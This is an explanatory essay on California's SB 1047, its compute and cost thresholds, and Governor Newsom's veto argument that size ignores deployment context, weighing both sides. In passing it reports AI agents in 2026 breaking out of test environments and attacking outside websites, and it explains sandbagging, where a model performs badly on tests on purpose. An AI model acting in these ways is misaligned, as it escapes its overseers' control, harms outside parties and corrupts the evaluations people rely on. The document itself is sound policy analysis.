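# Newsom's argument that SB 1047's model-size thresholds ignored deployment context

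## What SB 1047 required and what the veto message said

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have placed safety duties on the developers of very large AI models. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill defined the models it covered by size, measured by the amount and cost of the computation used to train them. Newsom objected that smaller models, which the bill would miss, might turn out just as dangerous, and that the bill set strict standards for even simple tasks when a large system performed them.

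In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside websites, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement like the one in SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His office announced the next steps, on mandatory standards and oversight, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

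### Training compute

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training uses data to adjust these parameters, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The totals are so large that engineers write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, not a computer's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running one for a week yields about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 chips running for a year. A law-firm summary of SB 1047 on Inside Global Tech confused the total with a speed, giving the bill's figure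 as 10^26 operations *per second*, which would require roughly 320 billion A100s.

Legislatures want to regulate dangerous models, but danger is hard to measure, especially before a model exists. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, can serve as a proxy. Heim and Koessler list several properties that make it suitable. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can calculate the figure at little cost and estimate it before training starts, because they plan before committing tens of thousands of chips. They also cannot easily cut the figure to escape regulation without ending up with a weaker model. Companies that rent out computing power can check it without seeing the model's design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves most startups and university researchers unregulated.

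The same paper calls training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts what the model can do, which in turn predicts the risk it poses, and each of these predictions is imperfect. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and closer tests to decide which safeguards their developers need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened on the day of the veto, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the quality that ought to attract scrutiny and the quantities that a regulator can measure.

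### Which models the bill covered

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor, defined a covered model as one whose training used both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The developer was to reasonably assess that cost using the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

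The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning a model that was not already covered did not produce a covered model, however much it cost.

The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the two compute figures. The two dollar figures would have stayed in the statute.

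| Figure | Enrolled text | Who could change it from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The agency, each year |
| Training cost | More than $100 million | Only the Legislature; inflation adjustment automatic |
| Fine-tuning compute | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The agency, each year |
| Fine-tuning cost | More than $10 million | Only the Legislature; inflation adjustment automatic |

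When updating the compute figures, the agency had to target models posing a significant risk of critical harm, the bill's term for the disasters it was meant to prevent. It also had to consider the compute used for covered models already identified as dangerous, similar federal thresholds, and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the updated figures. If the agency adopted no regulation in time, the original figures stayed in effect.

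The agency could therefore have raised or lowered the compute threshold, but it could not have brought a cheap model under the bill. Suppose that by 2028 a developer could train a dangerous model for $5 million. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold a thousandfold, the bill still would not have covered the model, because it cost less than $100 million. The bill's supporters presented this as an advantage. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit campaigning for the bill, assured readers in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (August 2024) that the $100 million floor would always remain, and stated that no model then available reached the threshold.

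The $100 million cost threshold may well have been harder to exceed than the threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using a chip rental price that they call rather optimistic. At that price, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continued, larger and larger training runs would have fallen below the fixed dollar threshold.

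The bill also defined a "covered model derivative," which could be an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, or a copy altered after training by means other than fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold for a new covered model could also qualify, but the enrolled text, oddly, lists such copies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, cheaper fine-tuning produced neither a new covered model nor, by that route, a derivative. The original developer's safety plan still had to address later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning at any cost.

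### Critical harm and reasonable care

The developer's safety duties aimed at preventing critical harm. The harm had to be one that a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled, and it had to fall under one of four heads:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
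- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The $500 million figures, like the cost thresholds, were indexed to inflation. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that repeated a published chemistry textbook would not have put its developer in breach. It also excluded harms from larger software if the covered model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to do damage. Most harms people associate with AI in daily life, such as a biased hiring decision or a leak of medical records, would have fallen far short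 of these levels.

Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, though they did not have to guarantee that none would occur. They also could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Both phrases come from ordinary negligence law, and the bill did not define them. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to a late draft, explains reasonable care as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, and notes that everyone is already expected to take such care under existing law.

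The bill told courts to consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of other developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Because of the comparison with other developers, the standard could rise as the industry's practice improved, or stay low if practice was poor across the industry.

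### What developers had to do, and when

Before training began, SB 1047 required a developer to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers with large resources. The developer also had to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown, halting the training and every copy under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people held, such as those downloaded from a developer that had published its model.

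The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, and most of its other duties depended on this plan. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, its tests for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions that would lead to a full shutdown. The tests had to account for what other people might do to the model after release. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it, and the developer had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and let the state Attorney General see the full one. Beyond these requirements, the bill left the particular tests and safeguards to the developer, who had to consider industry best practice and official guidance.

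Before using or releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and, as far as reasonably possible, make sure that investigators could trace the model's actions back to the model. The developer could not use or release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. "Use" meant use for any purpose other than training the model, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law, so it included use inside the company. The developer had to send the Attorney General a first signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model.

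The bill required the developer to review its protocol and re-evaluate its safeguards every year. From 1 January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. While the model remained in use, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a new statement of compliance annually. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own without a user's request, to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

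Only the Attorney General could sue under the Act's enforcement section. If a violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Courts could also award damages and order a developer to change its conduct.

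### Deployers and operators of computing clusters

A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or service. The same company often does both, as when it trains a model and sells access to a chatbot built on it. The bill's duties fell on the developer. A hospital that bought access to a covered model would have had no duties under the bill, whether it used the model to write appointment letters or to help decide which patients to treat first. It would have become a developer only if it had fine-tuned the model and exceeded both thresholds in doing so.

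The bill also voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability for a violation to a customer or anyone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

The *Section-By-Section Summary* states that the bill placed obligations only on developers and the operators of computing clusters, apart from a ban on contractors retaliating against whistleblowers. The enrolled text also placed obligations on auditors, whom the state could penalise for misrepresentations in their reports. The bill's only explicit reference to models below the size thresholds is in the whistleblower section, under which employees of a covered model's developer could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, covered or not. The drafting is untidy, since the bill elsewhere defined critical harm as something that only a covered model or its derivative could cause. The protection did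 not extend to staff at companies that made only small models.

Operators of computing clusters are the companies that rent out machines for training. The bill defined a cluster as a networked set of machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training or operation of models. The penalty for a first violation could be up to $50,000.

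### The veto message

Newsom (2024) explained the veto in a letter to the State Senate. He spent three paragraphs on his argument about model size and deployment context, meaning where a system is used and for what purpose.

Newsom begins by asking whether the threshold for regulation should rest on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, as it does in SB 1047, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He calls this question "key to the debate". Under the second option, a model's size would play no part. Newsom does not specify in the letter who would evaluate the risks, or at what point in a system's life.

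Newsom writes that by focusing only on the most expensive and largest models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" about control over a fast-moving technology. Californians might think the state had the danger under control when it was overseeing only some of the models. His reason is that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted. This is a forecast, and Newsom names no such model and no field in which he expects one.

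After a dash, the same sentence continues "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Read literally, this means that small dangerous models would emerge at the expense of innovation, which makes little sense. Newsom most likely means that the bill would hold back innovation and still miss those models. He does not specify whose innovation, but the bill's duties fell on developers of covered models, so he probably means theirs and the work of people who build on their models.

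The third paragraph opens with a call for adaptability, because the technology is "still in its infancy". Newsom then objects that SB 1047 takes no account of whether a system operates in "high-risk environments", helps to make critical decisions or handles sensitive data. These are three separate tests of deployment context. The first concerns the setting, such as a power plant or a hospital. The second concerns the decisions the system helps to make, such as who gets a loan. The third concerns the information it handles, so it could cover a system that makes no important decisions.

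Newsom refers here to AI *systems*, while the bill's definitions concern *models*. Heim and Koessler note that the field has no settled distinction between the two. They use "model" for the trained parameters and source code, and "system" for everything around them, such as the interface people use to reach the model. One model can be part of thousands of systems. Newsom's three tests apply most naturally to a system in use, and the bill's size thresholds to a model not yet in use.

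Newsom next objects that the bill holds "even the most basic functions" to stringent standards whenever a large system performs them. He gives no example of a basic function and does not identify which of the bill's standards he considers too stringent for one. The Governor of California's press release of the same day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), reproduces the sentences on deployment context and basic functions but leaves out the paragraph on smaller models.

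Elsewhere in the letter, Newsom agrees with much of what the bill's supporters wanted. Like Wiener, he says the state cannot wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also calls for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and accepts that California may have to regulate alone if Congress does not. But he rejects a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", apparently meaning evidence about where the technology is heading. The press release names three people who would help lead that work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

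## The case for regulating by risk and use instead of size

Newsom's paragraphs on model size contain most of a single argument, though he never sets it out step by step. With the missing steps supplied, it runs:

1. The law aims to prevent harm, and training compute and cost are only proxies for the danger of harm.
2. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, and on where and for what people use it.
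3. Size is a poor guide to both.
4. A rule based on a poor proxy is under-inclusive, missing cases it should catch, and also over-inclusive, catching cases it should not.
5. The state can assess a system's actual risk directly.

Therefore the law should look at actual risk, whatever the system's size.

Premise 4 connects the veto message's two complaints. The small-model complaint is that SB 1047 would miss dangerous models below its thresholds, and the basic-functions complaint is that it would burden harmless uses of models above them. A bar that served customers by height instead of age would make both mistakes, selling drinks to tall teenagers and refusing short adults. Raising the required height would turn away more teenagers but also more adults.

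Smaller models sometimes handle critical decisions and sensitive data, as with electrical grids and medical records, while bigger models sometimes do low-risk work such as customer service, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report on the veto that AI policy writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi. SB 1047 would have placed no requirements on the developer of a small grid model, but it would have required a safety protocol and a yearly audit from the developer of a very large model, even if businesses used that model only for customer service.

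These examples show that risk varies with use. They are weaker evidence of a gap in SB 1047, because the bill targeted only critical harm. Even without size thresholds, it would not have addressed a leak of medical records. The grid is the better example, since a long blackout could cause deaths and damage on the scale the bill was meant to prevent.

Supporters of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, accept much of this argument, so they recommend compute only as a first filter. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5, because a crude measure may still be the best one available when a law has to choose which developers to supervise.

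Premise 3 combines three claims that critics of SB 1047 often failed to distinguish: that compute is a poor predictor of capability, that capability is a poor predictor of harm, and that deployers are better placed than developers to prevent harm. Any of these could be true without the others, and each would call for a different change to the law.

### Does compute predict capability?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the most detailed case against compute as a measure. At the time, Sara Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the AI company Cohere's research lab, which turned the paper into a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

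Hooker argues that developers keep getting more capability out of each computing operation. Cleaner data reduces how much training a model needs. A small model can learn from text written by a larger one, a technique called distillation. New model designs can change the relationship between compute and performance, as they have before. Hooker points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which outperforms BLOOM with 4.5 percent as many parameters. However, a model's parameter count is not a measure of its training compute.

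Other improvements come after training and add little or nothing to the number of operations used in training. A model can work through a problem in steps, produce several answers and keep the best, or look up documents before it replies. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times. She also notes that users can now put whole books into a model's input. If someone supplies sensitive biological data that way, the number of training operations may be a poor guide to what the model can help that person do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules was still that models needed less and less compute to reach a given level of capability.

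Newsom warned of "smaller, specialized models" without naming a field, but Hooker's paper provides an example in biology. Models that work on biological sequences, such as proteins, typically need far less compute than general language models, and the White House executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold for them at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general figure. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that much. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training material. But Hooker says the models near or above the threshold do not appear decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Her example supports the idea that one compute figure cannot suit every field, but it does not show that a small model can be as dangerous as those SB 1047 targeted.

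Another objection, made by Hooker, is that no government has justified choosing a threshold of 10^26 operations over a larger or smaller number. Researchers can predict fairly well how training compute affects a model's ability to guess the next word of a text. They have been much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear, which is what a legislature worried about weapons or cyberattacks needs to know.

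A fixed compute threshold may also work less well over time. Hooker expects more dangerous models to fall below it as small models improve. Meanwhile, the number of models above it is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. That many could strain regulators and burden more developers than necessary. SB 1047's yearly updates to the compute threshold would have partly addressed these problems, but its fixed cost threshold would still have excluded the cheap but capable models that worry Hooker.

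Hooker's remedy differs from Newsom's. She recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically so that roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of models receive scrutiny each year. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that concern the government, and could compare specialized models with others of their kind. Compute could remain one of the measures if regulators specified how to count it. Her proposal would still regulate models rather than their uses. Her criticism of compute supports replacing SB 1047's trigger with a better one, but it does not by itself show that regulators should consider whether a model is running a power grid or a help desk.

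### Does capability predict harm?

The case for looking at deployment rests on a different claim, that someone who knew exactly what a model can do would still know little about the harm it will cause. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, no one can answer a question about safety without knowing the context in which people will use the model.

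Their leading example is phishing, in which a criminal emails victims to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself can be ordinary, such as a reminder to an employee about an approaching project deadline, with a request to open a file. The malicious part is in the file, which the model is never given. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, including marketing and other legitimate ones.

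Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model could refuse to write anything false and still help a propagandist, who would ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. They argue that a would-be bioterrorist can already find information on the internet, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Most of that person's questions to a model would concern ordinary biology, so a model certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

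Two writers used analogies to make this argument about SB 1047. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur and investor who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared a model to an electric motor. Because a motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, he argued, it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor. In an earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, Ng predicted that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close or make motors too small to be useful. In *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined a legislator in 1984 who foresaw remote-controlled bombs and hidden cameras and required Intel to certify that its chips posed no unreasonable risk.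 Intel could not sensibly do so, because the danger depends on the device someone builds around the chip.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering already assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on whether a frontier model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. In these terms, Newsom's three tests of deployment context are downstream, whereas SB 1047 was an upstream law.

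Hooker also supports part of this view. A compute figure describes one model, but many products pass their inputs through several models in sequence, or let a model use tools and interact with other models. A product built from weak models may be more capable than any of them. Two models with the same training compute may also pose very different risks if only one has had safety training.

Still, the argument is narrower than the analogies suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, in which a person tries to use a model for something bad or forbidden. They expect their argument to be weaker for other failures, such as accidents, and they exempt some content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. SB 1047 covered misuse, but also models that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Unlike an electric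 motor, which does nothing until someone installs it, an AI model can cause harm before it is deployed. The AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 attacked outside websites during testing, so a rule covering only deployed products would probably not have reached them.

The bill also shares some common ground with Narayanan and Kapoor, who want regulators to look at marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. SB 1047 applied a rough version of that test when it excluded harms from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere. Cullen O'Keefe, replying to them in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others in deployment, and that ruling out either in general does not help.

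### Who is better placed to prevent harm?

The third claim concerns who should bear the duties. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made it in August 2024, some weeks before Newsom named her as an adviser. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) wrote that no developer can predict every possible use of a model, so a law that holds developers liable for misuse will make them "pull back and act defensively". Li had a stake in the industry through her AI startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024).

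Lee gives the strongest version of the claim by listing what a regulator would need to know: whether the system can act in the physical world, to whom the company is selling it, and whether a person oversees its decisions. A hospital can answer these questions about the software on its wards, but the company that trained the underlying model usually cannot, because thousands of customers may have put it into thousands of products. On this view, the duties should fall on deployers because they have this information.

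Publishing a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and alter it, leaves the developer with less control over how others use it. Lee points out that a company such as Meta can add safeguards to a model but cannot stop others from removing them once it has published the weights. He thought SB 1047 came close to banning large models with published weights, because it made the original developer answerable for altered versions. Li feared the bill would hurt students and academic researchers, who depend on published models.

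Parts of Li's article do not match the bill that reached Newsom. She wrote that the threshold was a certain amount of computing power *or* a cost of $100 million, but a model had to exceed both. She worried that a "kill switch" could delete programs people had downloaded, but the enrolled text required developers to shut down only copies under their own control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic who supported the bill, answered her prediction argument in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He pointed out that SB 1047 did not require developers to foresee every use, only to put reasonable safeguards in place against a short list of severe harms. Ng's remark that no provider can guarantee against all misuse has the same weakness, since the bill required only reasonable care.

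Li's other objection, that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, still holds after these corrections. The bill left out these kinds of harm entirely, and lowering the compute threshold would not have made it cover them. Her objection fits Newsom's concern with critical decisions and sensitive data much better than it fits his warning about small dangerous models.

The claim about deployers fits accidents and careless use better than deliberate misuse. When a hospital deploys a model, the state can require a doctor to check the results, but a criminal who uses one to write phishing emails will ignore any such duty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look to others for protection, such as the companies that run email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They acknowledge that this shifts large costs onto the rest of society, and say that developers ought morally to bear some of them,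 though they see no legal tool for enforcing this. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Developers would therefore have more responsibility than the motor maker in Ng's analogy.

Moving the duties to deployers would not necessarily make regulation lighter. Lee says that SB 1047 was a "light touch" in some ways, and that rules for finished systems could easily be stricter and more burdensome for companies selling AI products. He prefers such rules because they lead to focused questions, such as whether an AI hiring tool discriminates against racial minorities.

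### What the veto message asserts, implies and leaves open

Newsom comes closest to asserting the second of these claims. He criticizes SB 1047 for ignoring deployment context, which makes sense only if context affects danger. But unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he never suggests that a model's capabilities are weak evidence about its risk. In fact, he asks for an analysis of how those capabilities are developing.

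Newsom at most implies that compute predicts capability badly. He writes that smaller models may become equally or more *dangerous*, which could happen in two ways. A small model might match a large one's abilities, as Hooker expects, or it might have modest abilities but be used in a sensitive setting, like the *Journal*'s grid model. The first would call for a better test of capability and the second for a test of use. Newsom does not indicate which he means.

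Newsom's emphasis on deployment suggests that deployers are better placed than developers to prevent harm, since deployers choose the setting, but he does not say so directly. He also does not specify whether the "bad actors" he wants the law to punish are developers, deployers or users.

Newsom's alternative depends on the phrase "actual risks", which has two possible meanings. It could mean the risk that a particular system poses, as opposed to an estimate based on its size, or it could mean risks that someone has demonstrated, as opposed to hypothetical ones. Newsom drew the second distinction twelve days before the veto, when he told a conference in San Francisco that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, as Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) reported. His veto message also praises federal work on "demonstrable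 risks to public safety", a phrase that Ng quoted with approval in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. If he meant demonstrated risks, the phrase fits poorly with his complaint about small models, which concerns a danger that "may emerge".

Newsom only hints at who would measure the risks. He mentions the federal AI Safety Institute and state agencies studying threats to critical infrastructure. The Governor of California press release adds that the state's Office of Emergency Services was examining energy risks with frontier AI companies, and would turn next to water and then communications. These studies cover whole sectors and would not determine whether a particular hospital's software, or a particular model, was risky enough to regulate. Newsom recruited experts to study "frontier models and their capabilities", so even his own inquiry began with the most advanced models.

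He also does not say when the assessment would take place. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody knows the full deployment context until the model is deployed. If Li is right that developers cannot foresee every use, they cannot supply that context in advance. An assessment based on use would therefore have to come later, product by product. Newsom does not address what should happen before then with a model that is dangerous as soon as it is trained or published.

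Press reports differed on what kind of law Newsom wanted instead. Brice reported that he wanted a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk environments, making critical decisions or using sensitive data. Marginal Revolution's *Newsom vetoes AI bill* (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a person familiar with his thinking said he would prefer a framework covering models of every size. A law could do both by covering all models in principle and imposing duties only for risky uses, but Newsom does not propose that in his veto message. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised his criticisms of the bill while the Legislature could still amend it.

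## The case for starting with the largest models

Defenders of SB 1047's size thresholds accepted that training compute is a rough measure and that some dangerous models would fall below the thresholds, but they still thought the law should start with the largest models. Their four main arguments each answer a different part of the governor's case, so a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

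### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler want training compute to determine which AI models get closer scrutiny, and they give two examples of thresholds that already work this way. In an ecological risk assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the risk thoroughly only if it does. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. A platform that large isn't necessarily harmful, but it has to do the assessment.

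They reach this view by comparing compute with other measures a legislature could use:

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose | Easy, and cloud companies can confirm it | Estimated before training |
| Tests of capabilities | Closer | Hard, and developers can game the tests | During and after training |
| Compute adjusted for better algorithms | Depends on the performance test chosen | Hard, with no agreed method | After training |
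| Estimates of the risk itself | Most direct | Extremely hard, with little past data | No reliable early figure |
| Number of users | Shows how widely people rely on a model | Countable once people use it | After release |

Some precautions are useless if they come late. A thief could steal a model during training, so the developer needs strong security from the start. Of the measures in the table, only compute is known by then. SB 1047 relied on this when it required developers to have protections against theft in place before training began.

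Compute is also harder to fake than a test score, which a developer could lower by making a model perform badly on purpose, a practice researchers call sandbagging. However, as Hooker pointed out, better training methods let a developer cut compute without losing capability. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model to train a new one can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations from scratch might then need 2 × 10^25, well under SB 1047's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute thresholds and have regulators correct the count for such methods. That would close some gaps but make the figure harder to calculate, and simplicity was one of its main attractions.

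Heim and Koessler concede other limits. Larger models do worse on a few tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how many malicious people can use it and how well society copes with attacks. The link between compute and capability could weaken if the main training run came to matter less, though they expect any such change to be gradual. They are least confident about specialized biological tools, for which data quality matters more. A threshold low enough to catch these tools would cover many developers. Here they come close to agreeing with Newsom's warning about smaller, specialized models.

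Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two investment firms that opposed the bill, called the threshold of 10^26 operations a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that the largest models with publicly known figures had used about 10^25 operations, and that there was good evidence they were not extremely dangerous. He said the next generation would be much bigger, and that its makers said they did not know what it would be able to do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities nobody has yet observed.

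The threshold separated models that people had already tested from models that nobody had yet built. This partly answers Hooker's complaint that no government had justified the number. But the justification weakens over time, because tests on 2024 models reveal little about a model trained later with the same compute and better methods.

Calvin admitted that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, and compared it to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A limit that changed with the traffic might be more sensible, but drivers would not know what it was. Similarly, a law covering every model that seemed dangerous "all things considered" would leave startups unsure whether it applied to them.

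Heim and Koessler would use later tests to choose safeguards, and let developers drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor of SB 1047, similarly said at a town hall that developers' obligations under the bill would be proportional to the risk they found, as covered in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published in May, Wiener assured developers that they were "in the clear" if tests showed no extreme hazard.

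That description fits the May draft better than the bill Newsom received. The draft exempted models shown to lack hazardous capabilities, but opponents forced that exemption out, as Mowshowitz notes on thezvi. The enrolled text required a yearly audit and a signed statement for every covered model, regardless of test results. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets a developer show that a model above its compute threshold poses no systemic risk. SB 1047's threshold therefore served as a filter, but it triggered heavier automatic duties than Heim and Koessler recommend.

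Proponents of the filter argument reject the governor's assumption that the state can assess actual risk directly. Nobody can do so before a model is trained, and assessment afterwards is slow and expensive enough that someone has to choose which models to assess. Proponents accept that compute is only a proxy for risk and that a rule based on it will cover some safe models and miss some dangerous ones.

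### The developer as the last checkpoint

Newsom wanted the law to consider where and how people use a system. Mowshowitz replies that a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and that a capable enough one can quickly be turned to almost any task. Once the public has access, people will use it for whatever it can do, and the developer has little control over them, or none if it has published the weights. A law against certain uses would not stop a hostile government or a terrorist group, and Mowshowitz doubts that it would restrain a future AI system acting on its own. The developer therefore has to look for dangerous abilities before release, because no one else can at that stage. Mowshowitz concludes that the ability to cause a catastrophe is a property of the model, the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

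The bill's sponsors made a narrower argument. Kagan observed that the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed were already illegal, and that this would not deter a terrorist organization. Calvin imagined Meta testing a future version of Llama, its family of published models, and finding that it could easily break into critical infrastructure. Meta adds a guardrail and publishes the model, and someone removes the guardrail at very little cost. Calvin thought Meta should bear some responsibility, since it could easily have foreseen the removal. He responded similarly to a comparison with engine makers, which resembles Ng's electric motor example, saying that a maker can be liable if its engine explodes when a driver misuses the car and it could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

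Wiener did not think the state had to choose between regulating models and regulating their uses. In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, an interview published by Lawfare (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he said that harmful uses should be illegal and that developers should also design models to reduce the risk. He added that some of the people who told him to regulate applications were also opposing bills that would do so.

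The argument is strongest for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the weights. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still watch for misuse, refuse customers and withdraw the model. Other people can also block attacks before they reach a victim, and Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of email scanners. Mowshowitz predicts that such defences would fail against the worst threats. Checks before release can also miss dangers. Heim and Koessler warn that it is very difficult to prove a model lacks an ability, so a developer could test in good faith and still release a dangerous model.

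If Mowshowitz is right, deployers are not better placed than developers to prevent catastrophes, and deployment context matters less for preventing them than Newsom supposed. But Mowshowitz's argument doesn't depend on model size, since a small model with published weights is just as impossible to recall as a large one. Taken alone, the argument supports putting duties on all developers of dangerous models, and excluding those whose models are small requires a separate reason.

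### Sparing startups and academics

The most common reason for starting with the largest models was the cost of compliance. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, described the exemption for small models as a proxy for exempting small companies. On this account, the size thresholds measured both how dangerous a model might be and how easily its developer could afford to comply.

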